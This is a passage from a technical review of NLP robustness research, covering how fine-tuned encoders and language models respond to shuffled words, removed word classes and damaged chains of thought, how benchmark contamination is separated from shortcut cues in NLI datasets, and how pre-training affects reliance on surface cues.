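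On CoLA, accuracy fell to 51%, about what a classifier should score if it correctly rejects every shuffled sentence. Shuffled sentences are not acceptable English, so its predictions match the original labels only for the half that were unacceptable before shuffling. The same kinds of network can therefore detect scrambled word order when the task requires it, at least when the scrambling is thorough. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), a BERT-based CoLA classifier still accepted 185 of 967 sentences whose words had been moved in groups of three.

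Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns, which often leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. The QNLI classifiers' answers stayed the same 94% of the time. One classifier correctly judged that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo answered a question about how long he had managed it. It made the same judgment, with 99% confidence, for the swapped question, "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Such examples are more informative than full shuffles because the altered question is ordinary English.

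In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each NLI pair in 100 different ways, never leaving a word in its original position. A RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on MNLI labeled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of the pairs it labeled at least one shuffled version correctly. Random guessing would also get at least one of the 100 versions right for practically every pair, so that 98.7% is much less striking than it looks.

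The average over the shuffled versions is more informative. When RoBERTa labeled the original pair correctly, it also labeled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly, an R of 56. A pure bag-of-words classifier would score 100%, since shuffling removes no words, so word order did affect RoBERTa's answers. InferSent, an older recurrent network, was closer to a bag-of-words classifier, at 84.2%. RoBERTa's score was similar on a Chinese NLI dataset (72.6%), but only 39.2% on the first round of ANLI, which is close to chance.

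After Gupta and colleagues shuffled one sentence so that no two neighbouring words stayed together, RoBERTa kept its original answer, right or wrong, on 79% of MNLI examples, 85% of SST-2 examples and 88% of QQP examples. They also tried other kinds of damage, such as replacing words or dropping the half of the words that mattered least to the classifier. Averaged over all kinds of damage, RoBERTa's confidence on MNLI fell only from 98% to 95%.

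People find such text hard to understand. Crowd workers judged 94% of Gupta and colleagues' shuffled sentences incomprehensible. When asked to reconstruct NLI examples damaged in various ways, including shuffling, as well as they could and label them, they got 35% right, compared with 77% for intact examples. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues chose 200 shuffled MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly and gave them to two NLI experts, who scored 58% and 38%. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage. The better expert's score suggests that a patient reader can still get some meaning from shuffled pairs.

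### How much order shuffling removes

Shuffling words may do less damage than it seems to. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured two kinds of disturbance. The global measure is the average distance that characters move, as a share of the length of the text:

IDC = (1/k²) Σ |new position − old position|

where k is the number of characters. The local measure, chrF-2, is roughly the share of neighbouring character pairs that survive. Turning "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." moves characters by 29% of the sentence's length on average, but chrF-2 is still 0.92. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." moves them by only 4%, but chrF-2 drops to 0.32.

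Clouâtre and colleagues damaged the GLUE test sentences in about 50 ways. In every network they tried, scores closely followed the measure of local structure and only weakly followed the measure of global structure. They conclude that models rely mainly on local structure. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extends the approach beyond English.

Scrambling letters disrupts spelling, the most local structure in a text, but it also destroys the words, so part of Clouâtre and colleagues' result is that networks depend on recognisable words. Their tests included networks that process single characters, which makes it unlikely that the tokeniser alone explains the result, but these networks depend on recognisable words too. Shuffling whole words gives cleaner evidence about local order. On RTE, Pham and colleagues' classifiers scored 76% when single words moved and 85% when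 groups of three moved together. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, RoBERTa also gave the right label to more shuffled versions when more pairs of neighbouring words survived, but the models still labelled about 66% of the versions with the fewest surviving pairs correctly.

### Removing whole classes of words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed all words of one class, such as nouns, instead of shuffling the sentences. BERT still correctly labelled one MNLI pair a contradiction when removing its nouns left only "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a". BERT scored 83.7% on intact MNLI, 69.8% with nouns removed only from the test sentences, 80.7% with nouns removed only from the fine-tuning sentences, and 73.4% with nouns removed from both.

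BERT performs better when both the training and test sets lack nouns than when only the test set does. Talman and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on artefacts even more when both sets lack nouns. A simpler explanation is that it has adapted to sentences without nouns during training.

Removing adverbs from the test sentences lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, almost as much as removing nouns (13.9), although the sentences had fewer than a quarter as many adverbs as nouns. The tagger probably counted "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the drop may reflect the negation cues in MNLI, but removing a "not" also changes what a sentence means. When only nouns and verbs remained, accuracy fell to 52.9%, an R of 39. The topic of a sentence is usually still clear from its nouns and verbs, so topic alone does not explain BERT's success on MNLI.

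The same group extended the test to eight GLUE tasks in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), using RoBERTa. The table gives R for seven of them, alongside Pham and colleagues' shuffling results. The two sets are only roughly comparable, because Pham and colleagues used three networks and started with examples the networks had answered correctly.

| Task | Words shuffled in test | Nouns removed in test | Nouns removed in fine-tuning | Nouns removed in both | Verbs removed in test |
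|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68 | 84 | 99 | 87 | 88 |
| MRPC | 68 | 84 | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| MNLI | Not tested | 72 | 96 | 81 | 81 |
| QQP | 66 | 55 | 89 | 83 | 87 |
| QNLI | 79 | 49 | 92 | 75 | 88 |
| CoLA | 1 | 28 | 62 | 54 | 7 |
| RTE | 51 | 19 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 78 |

QNLI is the least affected by shuffling but loses half of its above-chance accuracy without nouns. This makes sense if the classifier relies on words shared by the question and the sentence, since shuffling preserves those matches and removing nouns deletes many of them. SST-2 shows the opposite pattern, probably because adjectives and verbs often express opinions. On RTE, fine-tuning without nouns gave the same below-chance score, 47.3%, on intact and damaged test sentences, so the classifier may have learned to give every pair the same answer.

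Accuracy fell much more on ANLI than on MNLI. On ANLI's first round, removing nouns from the test sentences lowered a RoBERTa-large model's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% (R = 26), and shuffling lowered it to 35.5% (R = 5). Pham and colleagues found that shuffling had a milder effect on ANLI (R = 37). Talman and colleagues conclude that ANLI contains fewer artefacts. That is plausible, but ANLI's premises are also longer, and an example may depend on names and facts that are lost when the nouns are removed.

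### Recovering the order from the words

A classifier might also keep its answer on a shuffled sentence because the words allow only one sensible order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* tested this by searching for the ordering of a bag of words to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

A sentence of 20 different words has more than two quintillion possible orders, so GPT-2 cannot score them all. The search treats the problem like planning a salesman's route. Words are towns, and the distance from one word to another is the improbability of the second following the first:

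distance(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −log p(wⱼ | w₀ … wᵢ)

The shortest route through all the words would be the most probable sentence if each word depended only on the one before it. GPT-2 predicts each word from all the earlier ones, so the distances are only estimates and change with the word order.

The search starts from a random order. At each step it considers cutting the sentence in three to five places and rearranging the pieces, and uses the distances to pick promising rearrangements. GPT-2 then scores a batch of 128 complete candidates, and the best one replaces the current sentence if it is more probable. The search stops after 128 steps without improvement.

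For short stretches of text, it is possible to check every order. Given the earlier text in its normal order, GPT-2 ranked the true order of the next seven tokens first among all 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time. However, the passages came from a re-collected version of GPT-2's training data, so it may have memorised some of them.

Whole sentences were harder to put back in order. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, overlap with the original order (BLEU, from 0 to 100) was 77 for sentences of 5–9 words, 52 for 20–29 words and 31 for 40–49 words. The search recovered 47 of 250 sentences exactly. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, human judges rated just over half of the results as identical or similar in meaning to the original. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that reordering a sentence's words can rarely change its information substantially, but these ratings suggest many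 exceptions, even allowing for mistakes by GPT-2 and the search.

They then fine-tuned BERT on ordinary GLUE data and tested it on original sentences, randomly shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences that the search had put back in order. The table shows how much the search reduced the drop in scores caused by shuffling. Scores are accuracies, except for CoLA.

| Task | Original | Random order | Inferred order | Loss removed (%) |
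|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100 |
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 67 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47 |

BERT scored 18 points lower on MNLI with the words in random order. A bag-of-words classifier's score would not have changed, so BERT does use word order. However, a program can work out most of the order BERT needs from the words alone.

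### When ignoring order is not a shortcut

These results allow another interpretation of the shuffling experiments. If the words of an ordinary sentence usually determine their order, a classifier that ignores order loses little, and the regularity it relies on is a property of English rather than an artefact of how a dataset was built. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) similarly argues that few words become identical when their letters are scrambled, and that context should distinguish those that do, such as "form" and "from", because their meanings differ so much.

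People seem to exploit this redundancy too. Pham and colleagues cite a study in which scrambled sentences produced as strong a response as normal ones, as long as closely related words stayed near each other. Another study found that readers may ignore word order when one interpretation is much more plausible.

An experiment by Pham and colleagues also fits this reading, although they draw a different lesson from it. They first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task. The extra training made the model much more sensitive to shuffling, lowering its accuracy on shuffled QQP examples from 87.7% to 77.1%. Pham and colleagues stress that scores on intact text mostly rose, but the average gain was about one point on RTE and less than 0.2 points on the other tasks, except SST-2, where the score fell by 0.3 points. If ignoring word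 order had been causing many errors, greater sensitivity should have helped more.

Some failures occur on sentences whose word order is not redundant. The search turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse". In another case, the original joke had the winner of a bet pay the loser, and the search reversed the roles. In HANS, both "the doctor paid the actor" and its reverse are plausible, so a classifier has to use the actual word order.

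The evidence for redundancy comes from English. Whitammer and colleagues expect Russian, like Czech, to allow more grammatical orders of the same words than English, with little difference in meaning between them.

### Shuffled chains of thought

Models other than fine-tuned encoders can also tolerate shuffling. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before answering. They collected 300 chains from each of three models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shuffled all the words in each chain, returned it to the model that wrote it, and made the model answer immediately.

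| Chain given to the model | OLMo 3.1 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The random-word control replaced each word with one drawn according to word frequency, and accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues conclude that which words appear matters and their order mostly does not. But they describe the frequencies as those of the chain itself. Drawing from these should preserve many of the same words, often including the answer, so it is hard to see why this would reduce accuracy so much more than shuffling. The collapse would make sense if the frequencies came from all the chains together, because the control would then remove most of the numbers specific to a problem.

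In either case, the experiment tests whether a model can find an answer, not whether it can reason from disordered steps, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The chain usually contains the answer, often several times. Hiding the answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3% even when the rest of the chain was in order. Adding a false answer three times as often as the true one did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy on either original or word-shuffled chains, so the models did not simply choose the most frequent candidate. On programming problems, where the model has to write an ordered program, shuffling the words lowered OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.3%.

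### What an unchanged answer reveals

A classifier for MNLI has to choose one of three labels, even for nonsense. Its confidence on such text may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary sentences, because nothing in its training penalises a confident answer to a meaningless question. Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples. It recognised 97% of the damaged MNLI examples, while its accuracy on intact ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. RoBERTa can clearly learn to detect disorder, so its confident answers to nonsense partly result from what its training rewarded.

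Unfamiliar text can also lower a classifier's score even when the text still contains the information the classifier needs. For example, it can push the classifier towards one label, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found for large language models.

A model can still give the right answer on an altered sentence for several reasons. Talman and colleagues looked for remaining clues in 761 SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly without their nouns. A dictionary of emotional words gave the right sentiment for only 383 of them. For MRPC, they found that 76% of the correctly classified pairs still contained a word and its paraphrase, but they do not give the figure for pairs that RoBERTa got wrong, so it is unclear whether these clues helped. RoBERTa may also have inferred some of the missing words. When Talman and colleagues masked the first noun of an MRPC sentence and deleted the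 others, RoBERTa predicted the masked noun correctly 14.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the rest of the sentence was intact.

Identifying the cue requires changing the network as well as the text. Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads (components that mix information between tokens), out of RoBERTa's 144, that linked similar words in a QNLI question and its candidate answer. Switching off these 15 lowered accuracy on intact examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is direct evidence that the classifier relies on matching words even when the sentences are in normal order.

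## Separating shortcuts from memorised test items

A model may answer a damaged test item correctly because a cue survives the damage, or because the intact item was in its pre-training data. Memorisation was an unlikely explanation for BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. MNLI has been online since 2017, so memorisation is harder to dismiss for newer language models, which are trained on trillions of words of web text.

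Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set out what to expect in each case. If models recognise memorised items, damage should reduce their accuracy less on items whose text was in the pre-training data, especially on the benchmarks most likely to have leaked. If models rely on cues, damage should reduce their accuracy less on items that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, whether or not those items were ever online. That advantage should disappear when the damage removes the words that carry the cues.

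### How much exposure can matter

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from SST-5, a film review task with five labels. They then fine-tuned it and compared its accuracy on test items from the mixture with its accuracy on unseen test items. With 200 copies of each item among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the seen items. But memorising a label did not guarantee that BERT would use it in the task. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, BERT was 15 points better at filling in the masked label for seen items, yet less than one point better at the task after fine-tuning.

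Memorisation can also help a model when the wording changes. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote programming tasks with four options, where the right one depended on an arbitrary secret, so a model without the secret could only guess. Singh fine-tuned two models on the secrets for half of the tasks, repeating each record 32 times. Accuracy was 3 to 11 points higher on those tasks, and 3 to 10 points higher when they were paraphrased. Deleting every noun is a much harsher change than paraphrasing, and few test items appear online 32 times, but memorisation is at least a plausible explanation.

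### Damaged text and drifting answers

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models without fine-tuning them on the task, and asked for one-word answers. Four have public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and four run on a hosting service (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). They also fine-tuned four encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They damaged the text in 19 ways, mostly by removing or shuffling words as Talman and colleagues had done, and used a smaller set of changes for the hosted models.

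RoBERTa scored 47.3% on RTE after fine-tuning without nouns, and repeating the earlier experiments supported the suspicion that it had given every pair the same answer. The score is exactly the share of entailments among the test pairs, and three new runs averaged 62.9%.

Damaged text also pushed the language models towards a single answer. With nouns removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs and DeepSeek to 87%. Such a model scores close to chance even if it still assigns "entailment" a higher probability on pairs where that is correct than on other pairs. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had found similar preferences in GPT-3 and measured them with a meaningless input such as "N/A". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the preference on the damaged items themselves, by averaging each answer's log-probability over all items, and subtract this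 average before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose the average scores are −0.3 for "neutral", −2.0 for "entailment" and −2.5 for "contradiction", and one pair gets −0.5, −1.1 and −2.9, so the model's answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2, +0.9 and −0.4, so the corrected answer is "entailment", which is unusually likely for this pair. The correction does not use the right answers, but it spreads the predictions more evenly, which suits a test like MNLI, whose three labels are about equally common.

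The correction makes a large difference for the models that drift most. On MNLI without nouns, it raises DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49, and the published figures imply a rise from about 6 to 47 for Muse Glimmer. Mistral and Grok do not return answer probabilities, so their scores are uncorrected and may be too low. The table gives R, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds and a dash where there is no published figure.

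| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled | MNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
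| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | – | – | – | – |

When nouns are removed, the systems that answer directly keep 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The two sizes of OLMo 3 are almost equally robust to this removal on MNLI. Including five examples with the nouns removed in these two models' prompts helped no more than including five intact examples.

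The gap between MNLI and ANLI alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because MNLI is both older and richer in cues. RoBERTa, which has the same gap as the language models, is more informative because it had no test items to memorise during fine-tuning. Its robustness on MNLI presumably comes from cues it learned from the training examples.

Grok, which reasons before it answers, is the exception, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral's figures are 36% and 23%. Mistral and Grok are the two models without the correction, so the scoring may explain part of Grok's difference from the other systems. Grok's results also come from only 400 items per task.

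Grok may also infer some of what is missing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The models often guessed the question first in their written reasoning. On a school science test, the guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

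### Traces of the test items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways. They first masked one content word in each item and asked Qwen to fill it in. It recovered 56% of the words on MNLI, but mostly because the same word also appeared in the other sentence. When they masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 29% on MNLI, which is within the 27–34% range for the three rounds of ANLI.

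The next check, Min-K%++, measures how surprising a text's least expected tokens are to a model. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) explains, each token x gets the score

(log p(x | earlier text) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens that the model might have produced at that point. A high average over the lowest-scoring tokens suggests that the model has seen the text. For OLMo 3 32B, the average was −1.88 on MNLI but −1.07 and −1.03 on the first two rounds of ANLI. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model probably knew the source passages, not the test items. The measure is also weak. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), it scored only 50 to 60 at recognising Wikipedia training text, where 50 is chance.

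The most direct check was to search the training data. OLMo's developers publish theirs, and *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search trillions of tokens quickly. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and finding the first and last gives the count, usually in under 20 milliseconds.

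Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the corpus for runs of 13 tokens from each item. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. Among hypotheses of at least 13 words, they found 18 of MNLI's 448 and 18 of ANLI's 719. They then compared how much accuracy the models with public weights lost on items whose premise was in the corpus and on items whose premise was not. Seven of the 80 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, some positive and some negative, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was less than one point.

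This is evidence that exposure to premises does not make a model more robust, but a premise alone does not include the hypothesis or the label. The corpus contained too few hypotheses to test the effect of exposure to complete items.

The search also missed a likely source of NLI examples. It covered the main pre-training corpus of OLMo 2, because no index for OLMo 3 was available. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers added Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, only in a later stage of training. Flan also makes up 5% of the corresponding stage in *Olmo 3* (2025). The original Flan paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), includes MNLI and ANLI among its NLI tasks. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned MNLI's cues from training examples, as RoBERTa did, without seeing any test items.

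Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found a similar null result with two models they had trained on two trillion tokens. Removing test items that shared runs of eight tokens with the training data barely changed the scores on MNLI and SNLI. Only the 70-billion-weight model is informative, because the smaller one never beat chance on either dataset. The result may not extend to other benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

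### Items that the hypothesis gives away

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in MNLI's training hypotheses. It labelled 54.3% of the test items correctly without the premise, in line with the first hypothesis-only results from 2018. They called the correctly labelled items easy and the rest hard.

On three models, Qwen and the two versions of OLMo 3, the easy items lost fewer points than the hard ones. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points without nouns, 10.2 points after shuffling and 18.1 points without the premise. But when only nouns and verbs remained, the easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones on the three models.

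Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the loss of function words, including "not", "no" and "never". But this kind of damage also removes adjectives and adverbs, probably including "not" and "never". Keeping the adjectives and adverbs raised OLMo 3 32B's R on MNLI from 38 to 77, even though pronouns, articles and prepositions were still missing. Most of the harm therefore comes from losing a few kinds of word rather than function words in general.

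The reversal on MNLI, where easy items lost slightly more accuracy than hard ones, is also small enough that a difference in starting accuracy could explain it. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on intact easy items and 87.4% on intact hard ones, so its accuracy had more room to drop on the easy items. This makes the smaller losses on easy items under other kinds of damage more impressive.

The other five models did not show the full pattern. Muse Glimmer lost less on easy items only when verbs were missing or the words were shuffled, and DeepSeek only when the premise was missing. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were missing, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. The hosted models answered at most 2,000 MNLI items, so small effects are harder to detect. They may also use cues that the classifier misses, such as word overlap. Since their training data are secret,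 they may also have memorised MNLI.

### New items in two styles

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built a set of 368 items that could not have been in any model's training data. The premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, and none shares a run of 13 tokens with OLMo's data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed the instructions given to MNLI's crowd workers and received examples from its training set. For the cue-free style, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

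Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answer. The final set contains only pairs for which every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. It has 168 pairs in MNLI style, 148 without cues, and 52 made from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. The MNLI hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. The table gives R for both styles.

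| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
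| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns are removed, every model keeps more of its performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free items (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remain, every model tested this way keeps more on the cue-free items (62–74%) than on the MNLI-style items (42–59%).

This reversal is the strongest evidence in the study. Memorisation cannot explain it, because both sets are new. The MNLI-style items cannot simply be easier either, since performance on them would then drop less under both kinds of damage. Performance depends on which words survive.

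It is less clear that the surviving words act as shortcuts. If the premise is that a museum reopened in May, deleting "never" from "The museum never reopened" removes the contradiction itself, so even a model that compares the two sentences properly would get the pair wrong. In a contradiction without negation, the conflict lies elsewhere, often in the nouns and verbs, as in "The museum closed for good in May". Removing nouns damages such a sentence more than one with negation, and keeping only nouns and verbs damages it less. A model that used no shortcuts might therefore show some of the same reversal. Scores without any premise are clearer evidence that models can exploit cues, and on MNLI the six models with published figures keep 17–39% of their above-chance accuracy without one.

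The models also reach 93–98% accuracy on the cue-free items when the text is intact. They can evidently draw these inferences without the best-known cues, even if they rely on cues when the text is damaged. The items may still contain other cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had language models write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 86–96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's own hypotheses. GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by putting people in a swimming pool. A classifier trained on MNLI would not detect cues like this.

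The new set is small, and most items have a label from only one volunteer. None of the volunteers is a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer. With about 150 items in each style, a value of R is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so DeepSeek's gap of 53 to 49 is weak evidence on its own. The agreement between the eight models is more convincing, but they all answered the same items, so their results are not independent tests.

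When nouns were removed from the MNLI-style items, scores fell 11–28 points less on items the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. The difference was reliable for seven of the eight models, including Grok and the other hosted models. These models can evidently benefit from the same kind of cue, which makes the absence of that benefit on MNLI itself harder to explain.

### When background knowledge is enough

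A model can also answer correctly from damaged input because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. They damaged only the passages. The questions contain few useful cues. On the newest test sets, a classifier given only the question scored 64.5%, slightly below the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer.

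Most of the models answered "yes" more often as the evidence got worse, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used AUC for this comparison. On BioASQ, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no. With no evidence, the five models they compared kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC, versus 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. With only nouns and verbs in the passages, the models kept 83–96%, versus 38–47% on MNLI.

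The most likely explanation is that the models know a good deal about biomedicine. It is less likely that they memorised the questions. Without evidence, models did about as well on BioASQ fact questions newer than their training data as on older ones. There were too few new yes/no questions to repeat this check on the main test.

Knowledge may also affect the results on ANLI. Without the premise, GPT-4o keeps 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI but only 26% on MNLI, and DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer also keep more on ANLI. If ANLI differed from MNLI only in having fewer cues, the models should keep less on it. But many of ANLI's hypotheses are claims about people, places and events in Wikipedia, and a model trained on the relevant article may have learned whether a claim is true.

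## How pre-training affects the shortcuts a model takes

Sinha and colleagues argue that pre-training mostly teaches a model which words occur together. If they are right, that knowledge could make a classifier either more or less likely to take shortcuts after fine-tuning.

Pre-training might make word-level cues easier to learn. A pre-trained network represents "never", "nobody" and "nothing" similarly because they appear in similar contexts, so a few contradictions containing "never" might lead the model to associate all three with contradiction. *LEVI* (2024) also cites a theoretical result that misleading associations from pre-training can persist after fine-tuning when nothing in the labelled data supports them.

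Pre-training might instead protect against shortcuts. A network that starts from random weights has to learn every feature from the labelled examples, and single words are the easiest features to learn. A pre-trained network may already represent subjects, tenses and related meanings, so that a better rule is only slightly harder to learn than a shortcut.

The labelled data, rather than pre-training, may determine which shortcuts a model takes. If nearly every training pair with high word overlap is an entailment, any network may learn to rely on overlap, whatever it learned before.

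### A grammatical feature against a surface cue

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences that a grammatical rule and a superficial rule classified equally well. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed. The table shows a simplified version of one task.

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "ing" form | Contains "the" |
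|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, label 1 | Cats who eat the mice are purring. | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, label 0 | Cats who are eating some mice purr. | No | No |
| Test | Dogs who chase some birds are barking. | Yes | No |
| Test | Dogs who are chasing the birds bark. | No | Yes |

Every sentence contains a verb ending in "ing", so a model has to find the main verb to follow the grammatical rule. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the rule and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface cues, including sentence length and capitalised words, gave 20 such tasks.

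A model might follow the surface cue only because it cannot detect the grammatical feature. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on tasks with a single feature and no competing cue. Most models scored nearly perfectly. The main exceptions were on two grammatical features, which models with fewer than 100 million words of pre-training handled poorly. The researchers left the failed cases out of their analysis.

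The researchers pre-trained three models on each of four amounts of text and also tested the public RoBERTa, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. They also replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with sentences that followed the grammatical rule and contradicted the surface cue. A model that needs fewer of these sentences to adopt the grammatical rule favours grammar more strongly.

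| Words of pre-training text | Share of contradicting examples at which grammar starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Around 0%, with mixed results |

The models therefore learned to detect most grammatical features long before they came to prefer them. The public RoBERTa was the only model that usually followed grammar even when the word "the" matched the label perfectly. This is good evidence that enough pre-training can protect against at least one word-level cue. The type of cue also matters, since most models ignored sentence length, but models often followed capitalisation instead of grammar.

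The experiment included no model trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the point at which the preference changes is uncertain. The models also differed in more than the amount of training text, since the public RoBERTa also trained on news and web text, and some of the models trained on less text were smaller. More importantly for the co-occurrence explanation, additional text teaches a model more about both grammar and which words occur together, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

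### Learning from a few counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues, who built the HANS challenge set, left open how many contradicting examples a model needs before it stops using a heuristic. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) looked for such examples in ordinary training data. They fine-tuned some models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, and fine-tuned others on QQP and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS.

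| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

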